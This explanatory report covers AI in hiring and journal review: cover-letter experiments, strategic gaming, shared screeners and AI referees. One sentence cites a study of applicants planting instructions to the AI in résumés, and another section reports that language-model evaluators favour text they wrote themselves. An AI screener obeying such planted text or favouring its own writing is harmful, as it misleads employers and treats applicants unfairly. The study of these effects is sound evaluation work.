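Effort may still matter when people use AI. Most workers sent the tool's draft with little or no editing. A worker's chance of an offer was 0.29 percentage points higher on applications they spent one standard deviation longer editing, a difference equal to about two thirds of the average offer rate for letters written with the tool. Editing may have improved the letters, or people may have spent longer on applications for jobs that suited them. Either way, a score for similarity to the advert probably doesn't capture everything an employer notices in an edited letter.

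### Cover letters for graduate jobs

Findings about two-minute proposals for $100 coding jobs may not reveal much about cover letters for permanent jobs. *Labor Market Signals*, by Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues, reports an experiment with 137 students in the Netherlands who were close to graduating and looking for work. The students had about an hour to write a cover letter for an entry-level job at Philips, PwC, Rabobank or VodafoneZiggo. Only a randomly chosen group could use ChatGPT. Recruiters from the four firms then judged the letters without knowing that there were two groups.

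ChatGPT raised the ratings of applicants' letters by a little over 0.2 standard deviations, and weaker applicants gained the most. But recruiters were no more likely to say they would invite its users to an interview. They cared most about the applicant's motivation and the letter's clarity, and ChatGPT improved neither. It helped with standard parts such as the introduction and conclusion, but students repeatedly asked it for help explaining their motivation, without success. It cut grammatical errors by 39% but used longer words, and recruiters found the letters no clearer overall.

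A sample of 137 could easily miss a moderate effect on interviews. The students also used ChatGPT 3.5, the best free version in spring 2024. With a current model, an applicant could answer questions about their reasons and get a much more personal letter, so the part of the letter that was still informative in this experiment may be less informative now.

In a second experiment, 401 recruiters judged some of the same letters. One group knew which letters were written with ChatGPT, and the other knew only that some were. The first group gave higher ratings to the best letters written without AI, and was more likely to invite their writers to an interview. The second group did no better than chance at identifying the AI-assisted letters. Good writers who don't use AI therefore lose some credit when employers can't tell who used it.

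Abbas Nejad and colleagues used these results to calibrate a model of the job market. In their simulations, the loss from worse matches is up to 0.8% compared with a market where no applicant uses language models. Galdin and Silbert's 1% is also a simulated figure. The *Journal of Labor Economics* accepted the final version of the Abbas Nejad paper, *Labor market signals*, in February 2026.

Help with writing doesn't always make applications less useful. In 2021 Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton gave randomly chosen job seekers on an online platform a tool that suggested corrections to their short résumés. As Cui and colleagues describe it, the tool improved their job prospects, and employers were just as satisfied with the people they hired. A corrected résumé can make real skills easier to see. However, the tool couldn't write the résumé for them.

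### When AI makes an application more informative

*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright, 2026) models when AI makes an evaluator's job harder and when it makes it easier. In the model, the quality of a pitch is the sum of the writer's effort, expertise, boost from AI, and luck. The evaluator wants to know the writer's expertise but sees only the total. Everyone chooses the same effort, so effort doesn't help the evaluator tell writers apart.

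Suppose expertise and luck each have a variance of 1. Let *G* be the variance of the AI boost and *K* its covariance with expertise, which is positive if AI helps experts more and negative if it helps novices more. The share of the variation in expertise that a pitch reveals is then

(1 + *K*)² / (2 + *G* + 2*K*)

| Situation | *G* | *K* | Share revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, or the same boost for everyone | 0 | 0 | 50% |
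| Boost varies but has nothing to do with expertise | 2 | 0 | 25% |
| AI helps novices more | 2 | −0.5 | 8% |
| AI helps experts somewhat more | 2 | 0.5 | 45% |
| AI helps experts much more | 2 | 1 | 67% |

If AI helps everyone equally, pitches improve and the evaluator loses no information. If the boost varies, it adds noise, and the evaluator can't tell an expert from someone who is good at using AI. Pitches become more informative only if AI helps experts more than novices by enough to outweigh this noise. With these numbers, that requires *K* to be above about 0.62.

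AI can help people with expertise more than people without it. Cowgill and colleagues describe an informal test by Cleo Abram, who makes popular science programmes. She and a trained artist each made pictures with and without an AI image generator, and 3,000 people rated the results. Abram's pictures improved, but the artist, who knew which techniques and periods of art to ask for, gained more.

Pitches could also become informative again if AI helped novices so much that they overtook the experts, because evaluators could learn to prefer the less polished ones. Cowgill and colleagues think this unlikely, but there are hints of it in two other studies. Cui and colleagues found that the link between tailoring and job offers turned negative after the writing tool arrived on Freelancer.com. Kusumegi and colleagues found in 2025 that among AI-assisted scientific manuscripts, polished writing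 had come to predict worse outcomes. The polish itself may not have harmed those papers, since authors with weaker papers may rely on AI more. That is also a likely explanation for the rejections at *Organization Science*.

To measure the effect on evaluators, Cowgill and colleagues recruited 343 people online in 2023 to write pitches. Some had worked in either data science or management consulting and wrote as job applicants. Others had run businesses in either retail or education and wrote to investors. Each person wrote one pitch in their own field and one in the field they didn't know, then rewrote both with the option of using ChatGPT. Another 801 people with experience of hiring or investing in these fields estimated how likely each writer was to have experience in the field. They knew which pitches were written when ChatGPT was available.

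With ChatGPT, pitches got slightly higher ratings (2.91 out of 5, up from 2.83) and became more alike. Evaluators' errors rose by 4% to 9%, depending on the measure. They were also willing to pay $39.37 for a background check or market research, up from $37.27, which suggests they trusted the pitches less.

The headline figure overstates how clear the loss of accuracy is. The 4% is a rise in evaluators' uncertainty, and the 9% comes from a logarithmic scale that gives a lot of weight to very small errors. The average squared error rose only from 0.30 to 0.31, a difference that could be due to chance. It changed so little because, with ChatGPT, the share of estimates that were confident and right fell from 22% to 19%, but the share that were confident and wrong also fell, from 17% to 16%.

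Evaluators learned little from the pitches even without ChatGPT, so AI could do only limited damage to the pitches' value as a signal. Half the writers were experts, so an evaluator who answered 50% every time would have had an average squared error of 0.25. Without ChatGPT, the evaluators identified experts somewhat better than chance, but their average squared error was still above 0.25 because they were too confident.

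ChatGPT helped novices more than experts among writers from English-speaking countries, but helped experts more among everyone else. On the logarithmic scale, evaluators' errors rose by almost a fifth for the first group and fell by about a sixth for the second. The difference between the groups is statistically clear for errors on this scale, but not for how unsure the evaluators were. Cowgill and colleagues suggest that experts with limited English still know the English terms used in their field, so they can direct and correct ChatGPT, while novices with limited English can't.

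Real evaluators usually don't know who had help, so they can't adjust for it as the evaluators in the study could. The writers also had less at stake than people applying for real jobs. Today's models need much less direction than ChatGPT did in 2023, which may have reduced the advantage of experts who write in a second language.

### When an employer should ignore what applicants write

If AI skill varies a great deal and has nothing to do with the job, the formula above implies that a pitch reveals almost nothing. Qian and Yu show that in that case an employer cannot recover much information with any rule, even one that demands a higher standard or uses written work only for some applicants.

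In their model, an employer has a fixed number of jobs to fill and can observe each applicant's qualifications and work history, but not another quality, *x*, that also matters for the job. Applicants report on *x* through something they produce, such as a cover letter or take-home assignment, and they can exaggerate it. Exaggerating by a given amount is easier for people with more manipulation ability, *θ*, which doesn't help them do the job.

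Suppose the employer hires everyone whose report reaches a level *R*, and choose units so that an applicant will exaggerate by up to *θ* to get the job. An applicant then qualifies if *x* + *θ* is at least *R*, so the employer selects on *x* + *θ* although it wants a high *x*.

If *x* and *θ* are unrelated, follow bell curves and vary equally, the people who produce the top fifth of reports have an average *x* 1.0 standard deviations above the mean. Perfect information about *x* would raise that to 1.4. If *θ* varies five times as much as *x*, the employer mostly hires people who are good at producing reports, and the figure falls to 0.27. If *θ* varies ten times as much, it falls to 0.14.

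Qian and Yu prove that this happens under every rule, including those that give different reports different chances of success. As people vary more in their ability to manipulate, the rules that are best for society select almost the same people as a rule that uses only qualifications and work history. They call this strategic feature collapse. Employers on Freelancer.com moved in this direction when they gave less weight to letters and more to reputation.

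Applicants spend resources on required reports even when the reports no longer affect who gets hired. An employer who cares only about the quality of its hires has no reason to drop the requirement if it would hire the same people without it. But in some cases, applicants spend almost as much on their reports as the job is worth to them. Dropping the requirement would then save them nearly all of what they spend and leave the employer no worse off.

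The proof assumes that, among people with the same qualifications, manipulation ability is unrelated to the hidden quality. Cowgill and colleagues' results suggest that this isn't always true. Where experts benefit more from AI, a good report is also evidence of expertise, so the case for ignoring it is weaker. Qian and Yu cite evidence that AI tends to help weaker applicants more, but note that the studies don't directly test whether this holds among people with the same qualifications.

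### A second route for people without credentials

Hiring on credentials alone shuts out people whose abilities don't show in their record. Qian and Yu propose a two-track rule that recovers some of the lost value. The employer hires applicants with strong enough qualifications without asking them for a report. Some of the other applicants can choose to submit a report, and the employer hires those who meet a demanding standard that depends on their qualifications.

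The rule works because everyone has a limit on how far they will exaggerate. Suppose, among applicants with the same modest qualifications, *x* is 0 for weak candidates and 3 for strong ones, and *θ* is spread evenly between 0 and 10. The employer sets the standard at 10. A weak candidate would have to exaggerate by 10, which isn't worth it even for the most skilled manipulator. A strong candidate has to exaggerate by only 7, so the 30% of strong candidates whose *θ* is above 7 qualify. Everyone who gets in this way is strong, although most strong candidates are still rejected.

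If AI spreads *θ* between 0 and 100, the employer has to raise the standard to 100 to keep weak candidates out, and only the 3% of strong candidates with *θ* above 97 qualify. The second route still selects only strong candidates, but a tenfold increase in the spread of manipulation ability has cut their number to a tenth. Under some further assumptions, Qian and Yu show that the benefit of the best possible rule shrinks at the same rate, so a more complicated rule would hardly help.

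If the cost of exaggerating rises with the square of the amount exaggerated, successful candidates spend an average of 70% of what the job is worth to them in the first example and 97% in the second. The route therefore benefits society only if they are better than the people they displace by enough to justify that cost.

An employer also needs a task whose standard it can keep raising, which it can't do with a cover letter. A take-home assignment gives it more room to raise the standard, as long as it can make the assignment hard enough that weak candidates don't find it worth completing even with AI.

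## How applicants adapt to an AI evaluator

Applicants who can't choose whether a human or an AI evaluates them can still choose what to present. Some guess what an AI will rate highly. Others have access to the same model and can find out by testing their application on it before they submit.

### What people think an AI wants

People describe themselves as more analytical when they think an AI will assess them. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports this from 12 studies with 13,342 participants. In one, 513 people imagined applying to a college that would assess how they approached a task. Half learned that the assessor was an AI and half that it was a person. On a seven-point scale, the AI group rated their approach as more analytical (6.00 against 5.59) and less intuitive (4.20 against 4.82). Each difference is a little over 0.4 standard deviations.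 In four similar studies the effect ranged from 0.22 to 0.72, and in a representative sample of Americans it was 0.30.

This is probably because participants thought the AI would emphasize analytical qualities much more than a human would (5.79 against 4.19 on the same kind of scale).

Goergen and colleagues also tested this on real job seekers. They advertised two identical event-planning jobs on Upwork, a freelancing platform, one with an AI assessor and one with a human. The 278 applicants rated themselves from strongly intuitive (1) to strongly analytical (7). Ratings averaged 4.41 with the AI assessor and 4.02 with the human, a difference of 0.25 standard deviations. This is weaker evidence than the experiments because the researchers couldn't guarantee that the two groups were comparable, and the difference was only just statistically significant.

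Survey respondents have nothing at stake when they change an answer, so another study attached a reward. Participants ranked eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them, knowing that the ranking would decide whether they could join a pool of paid research participants. The ranks of the four analytical attributes add up to a score between 10, if they took the top four places, and 26, if they took the bottom four. A lower score means that participants presented themselves as more analytical. Three later studies used the same task and added a third group.

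| What the third group did or learned | Human assessor | AI assessor | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| (No third group) | 18 | 16 | – |
| Wrote down why their expectations of the AI might be wrong | 20 | 18 | 20 |
| Wrote down why the AI might be able to judge emotion and intuition | 20 | 19 | 21 |
| Learned that an AI would assess them first but a human would decide | 20 | 18 | 19 |

Asking people to question their expectations removed the effect, and asking them to think about the AI's emotional abilities reversed it. This is good evidence that their expectations cause the behaviour. Adding a human decision-maker halved the effect. Many employers use AI in the early stages and leave the final decision to people, so some of the effect probably occurs there too.

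In a further study, people described themselves twice, at least four days apart. Some faced an AI assessor on one occasion and a human on the other. Goergen and colleagues then imagined an employer who accepted anyone scoring above 6 out of 7 for being analytical. Under that rule, 27% of participants would get the job only if an AI assessed them. The researchers chose the threshold themselves, although other thresholds gave similar results. Some people would cross any threshold because they answer the same questions a little differently on another day, so the change of assessor can't explain the whole 27%.

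Another group in the study described themselves without being assessed. They scored 5.42 for being analytical, compared with 5.60 for people assessed by a human and 5.85 for people assessed by an AI. People therefore exaggerate for both, but more for the AI.

As with AI's help on pitches, the employer loses information because applicants don't all exaggerate by the same amount. The effect was stronger among younger people, and the researchers could not detect it above the age of about 62. Applicants may also be wrong about what the AI favours, in which case an employer looking for empathy could miss empathetic people who hid it.

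In *How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates' Behavior*, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) advise companies to be open about what their AI evaluates and to check regularly whether candidates are becoming more alike. If companies are open, applicants can correct mistaken guesses about what the AI evaluates, but they also learn exactly what to aim for. That helps the employer only if applicants respond by getting better at the job.

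### Gaming and improvement

Computer scientists call the study of how people adapt to a known scoring rule "strategic classification". The evaluator announces a rule, and applicants then change the features it scores for as long as the gain in score is worth the effort. According to *PAC Learning with Improvements* (2025), Hardt and colleagues first formalised the problem, and in their version applicants change how they look to the evaluator but not how good they are. Kleinberg and Raghavan later studied applicants who can also improve.

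*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) distinguishes gaming, which changes the evaluator's decision without changing the quality being judged, from improvement, which changes both. In the model of *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), each applicant can game, improve or do nothing, and gaming and improving require different amounts of effort and have different effects.

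In an invented example, an employer accepts anyone who scores at least 70 out of 100 on a test, and each applicant would put in up to 10 units of effort to get the job. Before anyone adapts, an applicant's score equals their real ability. Applicants can raise their score by learning the subject or by gaming the test, for example by memorising leaked questions. They choose whichever takes less effort, and give up if reaching 70 would take more than 10 units.

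| Situation | Cost of gaming, per point | Cost of learning, per point | Lowest ability that gets in | How | Ability after adapting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.4 | 0.6 | 45 | Gaming | 45 |
| AI makes gaming cheaper | 0.04 | 0.6 | 0 | Gaming | 0 |
| AI makes both cheaper | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0 | Gaming | 0 |
| Employer makes gaming harder | 1 | 0.6 | 54 | Learning | 70 |
| AI tutor makes learning cheaper | 0.4 | 0.2 | 20 | Learning | 70 |

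At the starting cost of 0.4 per point, an applicant can game by up to 25 points before the cost exceeds the 10 that the job is worth to them. The employer could respond by raising the bar to 95, which only people with a real ability of 70 or more can reach. This restores the accuracy of the test, but good applicants now have to game as well, and someone with an ability of exactly 70 spends everything the job is worth to them. Once AI cuts the cost of gaming to 0.04 per point, even a perfect score costs at most 4, so no bar keeps anyone out.

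AI can also make people better at the job, as in the last row. But if AI reduces the effort of gaming and learning by the same proportion, whichever was the better option remains so. In the third row, nobody learns even though learning takes a tenth of the effort it did before.

What an employer scores affects whether applicants improve or only look better to the evaluator. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* recommends rewarding features that cause good performance, because applicants can raise those only by improving. If a screener counts the programming languages named on a CV, applicants have a reason to list more of them. If it instead runs code that applicants wrote themselves against a set of tests, they have a reason to write better code.

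Models in this field differ greatly in how much adaptation they assume is real improvement. The classic ones assume none is. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) instead assumes that people who change their features become as likely to be qualified as those who already had those features. This is reasonable for someone who passes a demanding supervised exam, but not for someone who pastes keywords into a CV.

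Gaming can be fair, for example when a qualified applicant games a screener that would mark them down for a career break irrelevant to the job. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* notes that some scholars see gaming as a way for people to keep some control over decisions about them, and that this can be legitimate.

### Letting the evaluator's own model write the application

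An applicant who doesn't know an AI screener's scoring rule can ask the same model, or a similar one, to write the application. Language models tend to favour their own writing, and *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) measures how strongly they do so with résumés.

One study used 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models came into common use. Nine models each wrote a new version of the short summary at the top, using the facts in the rest of the résumé. Each model then compared its own summary with the human one for the same candidate and picked the stronger.

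Xu and colleagues define self-preference as a model's chance of picking its own version minus its chance of picking the human one. After they adjusted for measures of writing quality, self-preference was 67% to 82% for the five larger models. A self-preference of 82% means the model chose its own version 91% of the time and the human version 9% of the time. The smaller models had much weaker preferences, and the smallest had none.

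Adjusting for quality is difficult because a model may choose its own summaries partly because they are clearer in ways the measures miss. Xu and colleagues therefore had people compare some of the pairs. The three models they checked this way usually chose their own summary even when people thought the original was better.

In a simulation of shortlisting in 24 occupations, each pool contained five people's résumés in two versions, one with a human-written summary and one with a summary written by the evaluator. The evaluator chose four of the ten. Résumés with the evaluator's summary were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, with the largest advantages in fields such as sales and accounting. If this carried over to real hiring, an applicant with a 20% chance of being shortlisted could raise it to between 25% and 32% by using the same model as the evaluator.

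The evidence that applicants need the evaluator's own model rather than any good model is much weaker. When Xu and colleagues compared models with each other, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries by 12% to 16% after adjustment, GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own, and LLaMA-3.3-70B showed little preference. None of these preferences was statistically significant when measured against human judgements of quality.

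The models in that study date from 2024 or earlier, and they saw only the summaries. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) used newer models and gave them more to read. Eleven models wrote cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs. Nine of them also scored all the letters from 1 to 10, both with and without the candidate's CV.

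The choice of writing tool affected scores much less when the evaluator also had the CV. When it had only the letter, letters written with the most favoured tool scored 0.45 points above the average for the same candidate. With the CV included, the largest gain was 0.12 points. Evaluators also showed little preference for their own letters. The largest preference was 0.22 points, for DeepSeek V4 Flash, and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed none.

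The two smallest models, which people can run free on a laptop, did worst. With the CV included, letters by Llama-3.1-8B beat those of other models only 36% of the time, compared with 56% for the best tool. Pagan and colleagues calculated how this could affect a shortlist of 25 from a pool of 50. They used the worst combination they found, in which the 25 stronger candidates all used Llama-3.1-8B and the 25 weaker ones all used DeepSeek V3.2. About two of the stronger candidates would lose their places even if everyone used the same tool, because adding a letter changes the scores somewhat. The difference in tools would displace roughly two more. In a real pool, strong and weak candidates would use a mixture of tools, so the average effect would be smaller.

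Some tools seem to do better because of ordinary features of the letters they produce. The evaluators gave higher scores to letters that resembled the job advert, and this mattered almost three times as much as the next feature, how easy the letter was to read. Such features explained nearly all the differences between tools, so any recognition of a particular model's writing could explain little. On Freelancer.com, employers had learned to give less weight to tailored letters because tailoring no longer predicted good work. An employer that uses a language model to read letters may unintentionally reward tailoring again.

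Applicants gain more from using a capable model than from matching the employer's, and they rarely know which model the employer uses. A paid model can be worth its price to someone who would otherwise use a weak free one. Neither study observed how real applicants choose their tools. The gains depend on other applicants not doing the same, because a shortlist has a fixed number of places. Once everyone uses a favoured tool, nobody has an advantage, but anyone who stops using it is at a disadvantage.

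Xu and colleagues tested two remedies for self-preference. Telling the evaluator to ignore whether a human or an AI had written the text cut GPT-4o's self-preference from 82% to 61% and LLaMA-3.3-70B's from 79% to 30%. Adding two small models and taking a majority vote cut them to 30% and 23%. The vote may be less useful than these figures suggest, because even random votes would reduce self-preference. If two coin tosses replaced the small models, they would outvote GPT-4o a quarter of the time and cut its self-preference to 41%. They would also weaken its ability to recognise a better candidate just as much, so an employer would need to check that the vote still picks good people.

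Some applicants put instructions to the AI in their résumés. *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (2026) found that this tactic distorts rankings most when the candidates are of similar quality and few of them use it.

### Running the journal's AI referee first

Authors may be able to check in advance what a journal's AI will flag. In August 2026 Refine, an AI referee that economists built to run technical checks on papers, announced partnerships with two leading economics publishers. The economist Luis Garicano pointed out that authors will run such a tool before they submit, so "the AI referee will find nothing new" when the journal runs it.

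*The Value of Peer Review and the Reward to Reputation* models this. A journal's experts have time for only a quarter of the papers, and they judge those without error. An AI screen checks the rest, passing 75% of the good papers and 20% of the weak ones. Authors can run the same screen beforehand and, for a price, fix whatever it would catch. The model assumes these fixes don't affect whether the paper is good, which depends on things only an expert can judge. The table applies these numbers to 1,000 papers, of which 200 are good.

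| | Good papers approved | Weak papers approved | Good share of approved papers | Good share of other papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody fixes anything | 163 | 120 | 58% | 5% |
| Everyone fixes what the screen would catch | 200 | 600 | 25% | 0% |

When everyone fixes their papers, the screen approves all 750 papers it reads. The journal rejects only the 200 weak papers that reach its experts.

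Readers in the model can't judge a paper themselves, so they value it at its chance of being good. If a paper known to be good has a value of 1, approval is worth 0.52 to an author in the first row (0.58 minus 0.05, calculated before rounding) and 0.25 in the second.

Every author with a flagged paper fixes it if the cost is low enough, and none do if it is high enough. In between, only some do, and the value of approval settles where fixing just breaks even. Suppose fixing a paper costs 0.3. The fix helps only if the paper goes to the screen instead of an expert, which happens three times in four, so fixing is worthwhile if approval is worth more than 0.3 / 0.75 = 0.4. If approval were worth more than that, every author with a flagged paper would fix it, and the approved pool would get worse, lowering the value of approval. If approval were worth less than 0.4, nobody would fix their paper,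 the screen would work as intended, and approval would be worth 0.52 again. The value therefore settles at 0.4, however good the screen looked in trials.

If authors have to buy the report and the fixes together, before seeing whether their paper would fail, the least confident authors are the most willing to pay. They are also the most likely to have weak papers, so the screen becomes less accurate on the papers the journal most needs it to catch.

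The screen also rejects a quarter of the good papers it reads. These mistakes matter more when good work is common, and approval can then gain value instead of losing it. If 60% of papers are good, the value of approval rises slightly after everyone fixes their papers, from 0.64 to 0.67.

The model makes a strong assumption that fixes leave quality unchanged. An author who corrects a faulty proof because the tool found the error has improved the manuscript, and readers benefit even if the journal's own check then finds nothing. The paper acknowledges this benefit but leaves it out of the model. Pre-testing improves a manuscript when the tool flags real mistakes, but it is gaming when the tool flags things that merely look bad. The journal's check may also be why authors look for mistakes at all, so it can be useful even if it never catches one.

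Pre-testing works best when applicants can run the evaluator as often as they like, as they can with a model that anyone can use through a chatbot. When applicants can take an AI interview only once, they can still practise with similar tools.

### When many employers use one model

Learning what an AI evaluator favours helps applicants more if many employers use it. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 60% of the hundred largest American companies used products from HireVue, a hiring software firm, in 2023. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) reports that virtually all Fortune 500 companies use AI screening software from Workday. These companies may use different products and settings, so they don't necessarily share a model.

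In an invented example, a job seeker has a 50% chance of getting past an employer's AI screener, and a 10% chance of being hired by each employer whose screener she passes. If every employer has its own independent screener, each application has a 5% chance of success. If they all use the same screener, she is either passed by every employer or rejected by every employer at that stage.

| Applications | Chance of at least one job, separate screeners | Chance of at least one job, shared screener |
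|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 33% |
| 30 | 79% | 48% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% |

With a shared screener, she can't raise her chance above 50% by sending more applications, but adapting to the screener becomes far more valuable. Suppose she plans 30 applications, and some work on her CV would raise her chance of passing a screener from 50% to 60%. If the employers use separate screeners and the work helps with only one of them, her overall chance rises by 0.2 percentage points. If all 30 share the screener, it rises by almost 10 points.

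A shared screener also affects how long people should keep applying. After ten rejections, the chance that the applicant is someone the shared screener passes has fallen from 50% to 26%, so her next application is about half as likely to succeed as her first. Knowing this would give her more reason to stop or to change her CV, but if she believes that each employer judges her independently, she will keep sending applications that probably nobody reads.

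Bommasani and colleagues provide the best evidence from real hiring. They obtained records from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants with online games measuring traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of thinking. The records cover almost 4.2 million applications from about 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. For each role, pymetrics usually trained a model to distinguish the client's current employees from other people by how they played the games. On average, the models recommended 58% of the applicants for each position. Employers made the final decisions but were unlikely to consider anyone the model hadn't recommended.

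A new application often wasn't an entirely fresh chance. pymetrics reused applicants' game results for any other application within 330 days, so they couldn't improve their results by playing again. In 142 pairs of employers, both used at least one identical model, so anyone who applied to both for those jobs got the same score twice, though few people applied to two such employers.

An applicant's outcomes were also linked across employers that used different models. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation, compared with about 3% if each position had independently rejected 42% of its applicants. Among those who applied to ten, 4% received none, compared with fewer than one in a thousand under the same assumption. These benchmarks are rough because positions reject different shares of their applicants, but Bommasani and colleagues allowed for this and still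 found more repeated rejection than chance would produce.

They also asked pymetrics to run 939 applicants through 495 of its models. Every applicant would have received a recommendation from at least 52 of them. But when they considered only the kinds of positions each person might plausibly apply for, an applicant needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

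It is harder to tell how much of this comes from employers sharing a vendor, because employers who judged applicants separately would also often reject the same weaker candidates. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of how good the applicants were. They compared their results with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies, where repeated rejection was no more common than chance would predict. But those fictitious applicants were designed to be about equally attractive, so there was little reason for the same ones to fail everywhere. The comparison would be more convincing if separate evaluators had judged real applicants who differed in quality.

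Employers that choose different language models may not get independent judgements. In the experiment by Pagan and colleagues, nine evaluators from four companies ranked candidates in very similar orders, with an average correlation of 0.91 to 0.92. Much of that agreement may be justified, since half of each pool had been chosen to fit the job better than the other half. The evaluators agreed less about which tool had written the best letter for a given candidate, with a correlation of 0.63 for letters alone and 0.27 with the CV. An applicant who learns to write for one model would therefore gain some, but not all, of the same advantage with the others.

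Journals can have the same problem within a single decision. *The Value of Peer Review and the Reward to Reputation* cites work by the economist Joshua Gans on editors who give all the referees the same AI report. Each referee may become more accurate, but they start to make the same mistakes. If two referees are each wrong 20% of the time and err independently, both are wrong about 4% of papers. If a shared report cuts each one's error rate to 15% but makes them err together, both are wrong about 15%, and the editor sees no disagreement that would prompt a closer look. An author who has already run the same AI would know which mistakes it tends to miss. Gans suggests the editor may do better to keep the report private or show it to only one referee.

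## Whether AI screening relieves the evaluators

If AI halves the human work on each submission, evaluators have less to do unless submissions double. In general, a tool that removes a share *s* of the work per submission no longer reduces the total workload once submissions have risen by *s*/(1 − *s*). An 11% rise in submissions cancels a 10% saving, and a 90% saving is cancelled when submissions reach ten times their original number.

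Virginia Tech is near the middle of this range. Its model replaced one of the two people who used to read each essay, so a little over half of the human reading remains, including the extra readings when the scores disagree. The number of essays would have to nearly double before the staff were as busy as before. Colleges that adopted the shared application form gained only about 12% more applications, so faster reading alone seems unlikely to cancel out the time saved. But the university's figure of 8,000 hours only estimates reading time, not whether more people applied afterwards. Applications had already risen when the SAT became optional, so a simple count of later ones wouldn't show whether AI screening attracted more applicants.

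Journals are harder to relieve, because the part of refereeing that AI does best is only part of the job.

### Removing papers and attracting them

*Certification under Cheap Generation* models a journal that uses AI to check whether papers are technically sound. The journal receives genuine contributions, flawed papers, and papers that are sound but too insignificant to publish, which I will call minor papers. The AI detects some of the flawed papers and never rejects a sound one. It can't remove minor papers, because it finds nothing wrong with them. If it detects a share *d* of the flawed papers, the referees receive

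genuine papers + (1 − *d*) × flawed papers + minor papers

The average time in review is 1/(capacity − load), where capacity is the number of papers the referees can handle in a year and load is the number they receive. The wait therefore grows very quickly as the load approaches capacity.

The table works through an invented journal that receives 100 genuine papers a year. Each row adds one change to the row above.

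| Change | Flawed papers submitted | Minor papers submitted | Papers referees receive | Papers referees can handle | Average time in review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60 | 40 | 200 | 206 | 2 months |
| AI detects half the flawed papers | 60 | 40 | 170 | 206 | 10 days |
| A third of the flawed papers stop coming | 40 | 40 | 160 | 206 | 8 days |
| Cheaper writing doubles flawed and minor papers | 80 | 80 | 220 | 206 | Backlog keeps growing |
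| AI lets referees handle 10% more papers | 80 | 80 | 220 | 227 | Just under 2 months |

The third row shows deterrence. People submit flawed papers if the expected gain from reaching a referee outweighs the effort of producing them, and detection lowers that gain. In the fourth row, AI has also made papers easier to produce, so people submit more of them.

The wait falls only if the papers the AI removes, plus the extra papers it frees referees to handle, outnumber the additional submissions. Between the first and last rows, submissions rise from 200 to 260. The AI removes 40 papers and the referees can handle about 21 more, which only just covers the increase. An editor comparing the two years would see almost no relief. But if writing had become easier and the journal had no AI screen, the referees would have received 300 papers.

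The most useful kind of screening depends on which papers the journal receives. If it received 40 flawed and 120 minor papers, a tool that recognised minor papers would save three times as much work as an equally good detector of flaws, provided both deterred authors equally. *Certification under Cheap Generation* argues that the mix is shifting towards minor papers, partly because editors at *Organization Science* seem to reject AI-written papers more for their small contribution than for technical errors. But recognising significance is harder to automate safely than detecting flaws, because a tool that mistakes unfamiliar work for minor work also shortens the queue by turning away papers the journal would want.

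Even checks for flaws can fail in this way. The paper cites a journal founded by AI agents, where referees who read only the text flagged 11 of 16 flawed drafts but also 10 of 16 corrected versions. At similar error rates, most of the papers rejected in the example above would be sound.

A shorter wait also attracts more submissions from genuine authors. If nothing else changes, these can't bring the wait all the way back to its old length, because the shorter wait is what attracted them. But good screening can also make the journal's approval more valuable, and enough authors may then submit that the wait ends up longer than before.

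The model's worst case arises when referees can't tell minor papers from genuine ones. Approval loses value as minor papers increase, so genuine authors leave, which lowers its value further. In the paper's numerical example, referees have capacity for 1.5 times the number of genuine authors. When the minor papers reaching referees equal 0.1 times that number, 97% of genuine authors submit. At 0.4 times, 73% do, and just beyond 0.68 times, the share drops from about 29% to zero. Better screening keeps the journal away from this point, but once genuine authors have left, removing minor papers doesn't by itself bring them back. The collapse requires referees to approve some minor papers. If they approved none, many minor papers would cause delay but not this collapse.

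All of this depends on how strongly detection deters people from submitting, which the paper doesn't estimate. It suggests measuring this by observing how submissions respond when a journal changes its screening for unrelated reasons.

### Papers that no referee reaches

An overloaded journal can also protect its referees without AI, by rejecting the papers they have no time to read. *The Value of Peer Review and the Reward to Reputation* compares this with having AI check those papers. The table uses the assumptions from this paper's earlier example, before authors learn to pass the screen: 1,000 papers, 200 of them good, and experts with time to read a quarter of the 1,000.

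| | Journal rejects unread papers | AI checks unread papers |
|---|---|---|
| Good papers approved | 50 | 163 |
| Weak papers approved | 0 | 120 |
| Chance of approval for a good paper | 25% | 81% |
| Chance of approval for a weak paper | 0% | 15% |
| Value of approval to an author | 0.84 | 0.52 |

The experts do the same amount of work in both columns. With AI the journal approves over three times as many good papers, but approval is worth less because it no longer guarantees that a paper is good. With these error rates, approval becomes worth more with AI once over 41% of papers are good. At 60%, it is worth 0.64 when AI checks papers and 0.47 when the journal rejects papers unread, because rejecting papers unread leaves so many good ones without approval that the lack of it is only weak evidence that a paper is bad.

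When the journal rejects the papers it doesn't read, an author who knows that a paper is weak gains nothing by sending it. With AI checks, the expected gain from a weak paper is 15% of 0.52, or about 0.08, so anyone who can submit one for less than that will do so. AI checks also double the expected gain from a good paper, from 0.21 to 0.42.

Rejecting unread papers also discourages further growth in submissions. If submissions doubled, with the same mix of good and weak papers and no more expert time, a good paper's chance would halve to 12.5%, and its expected gain would fall from 0.21 to 0.10. With AI checks, a weak paper's expected gain would stay at about 0.08, because a smaller chance of being read by an expert would offset its lower value if approved. AI checks therefore let the journal consider more papers, but they also remove a deterrent to submitting.

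### When referees have less reason to volunteer
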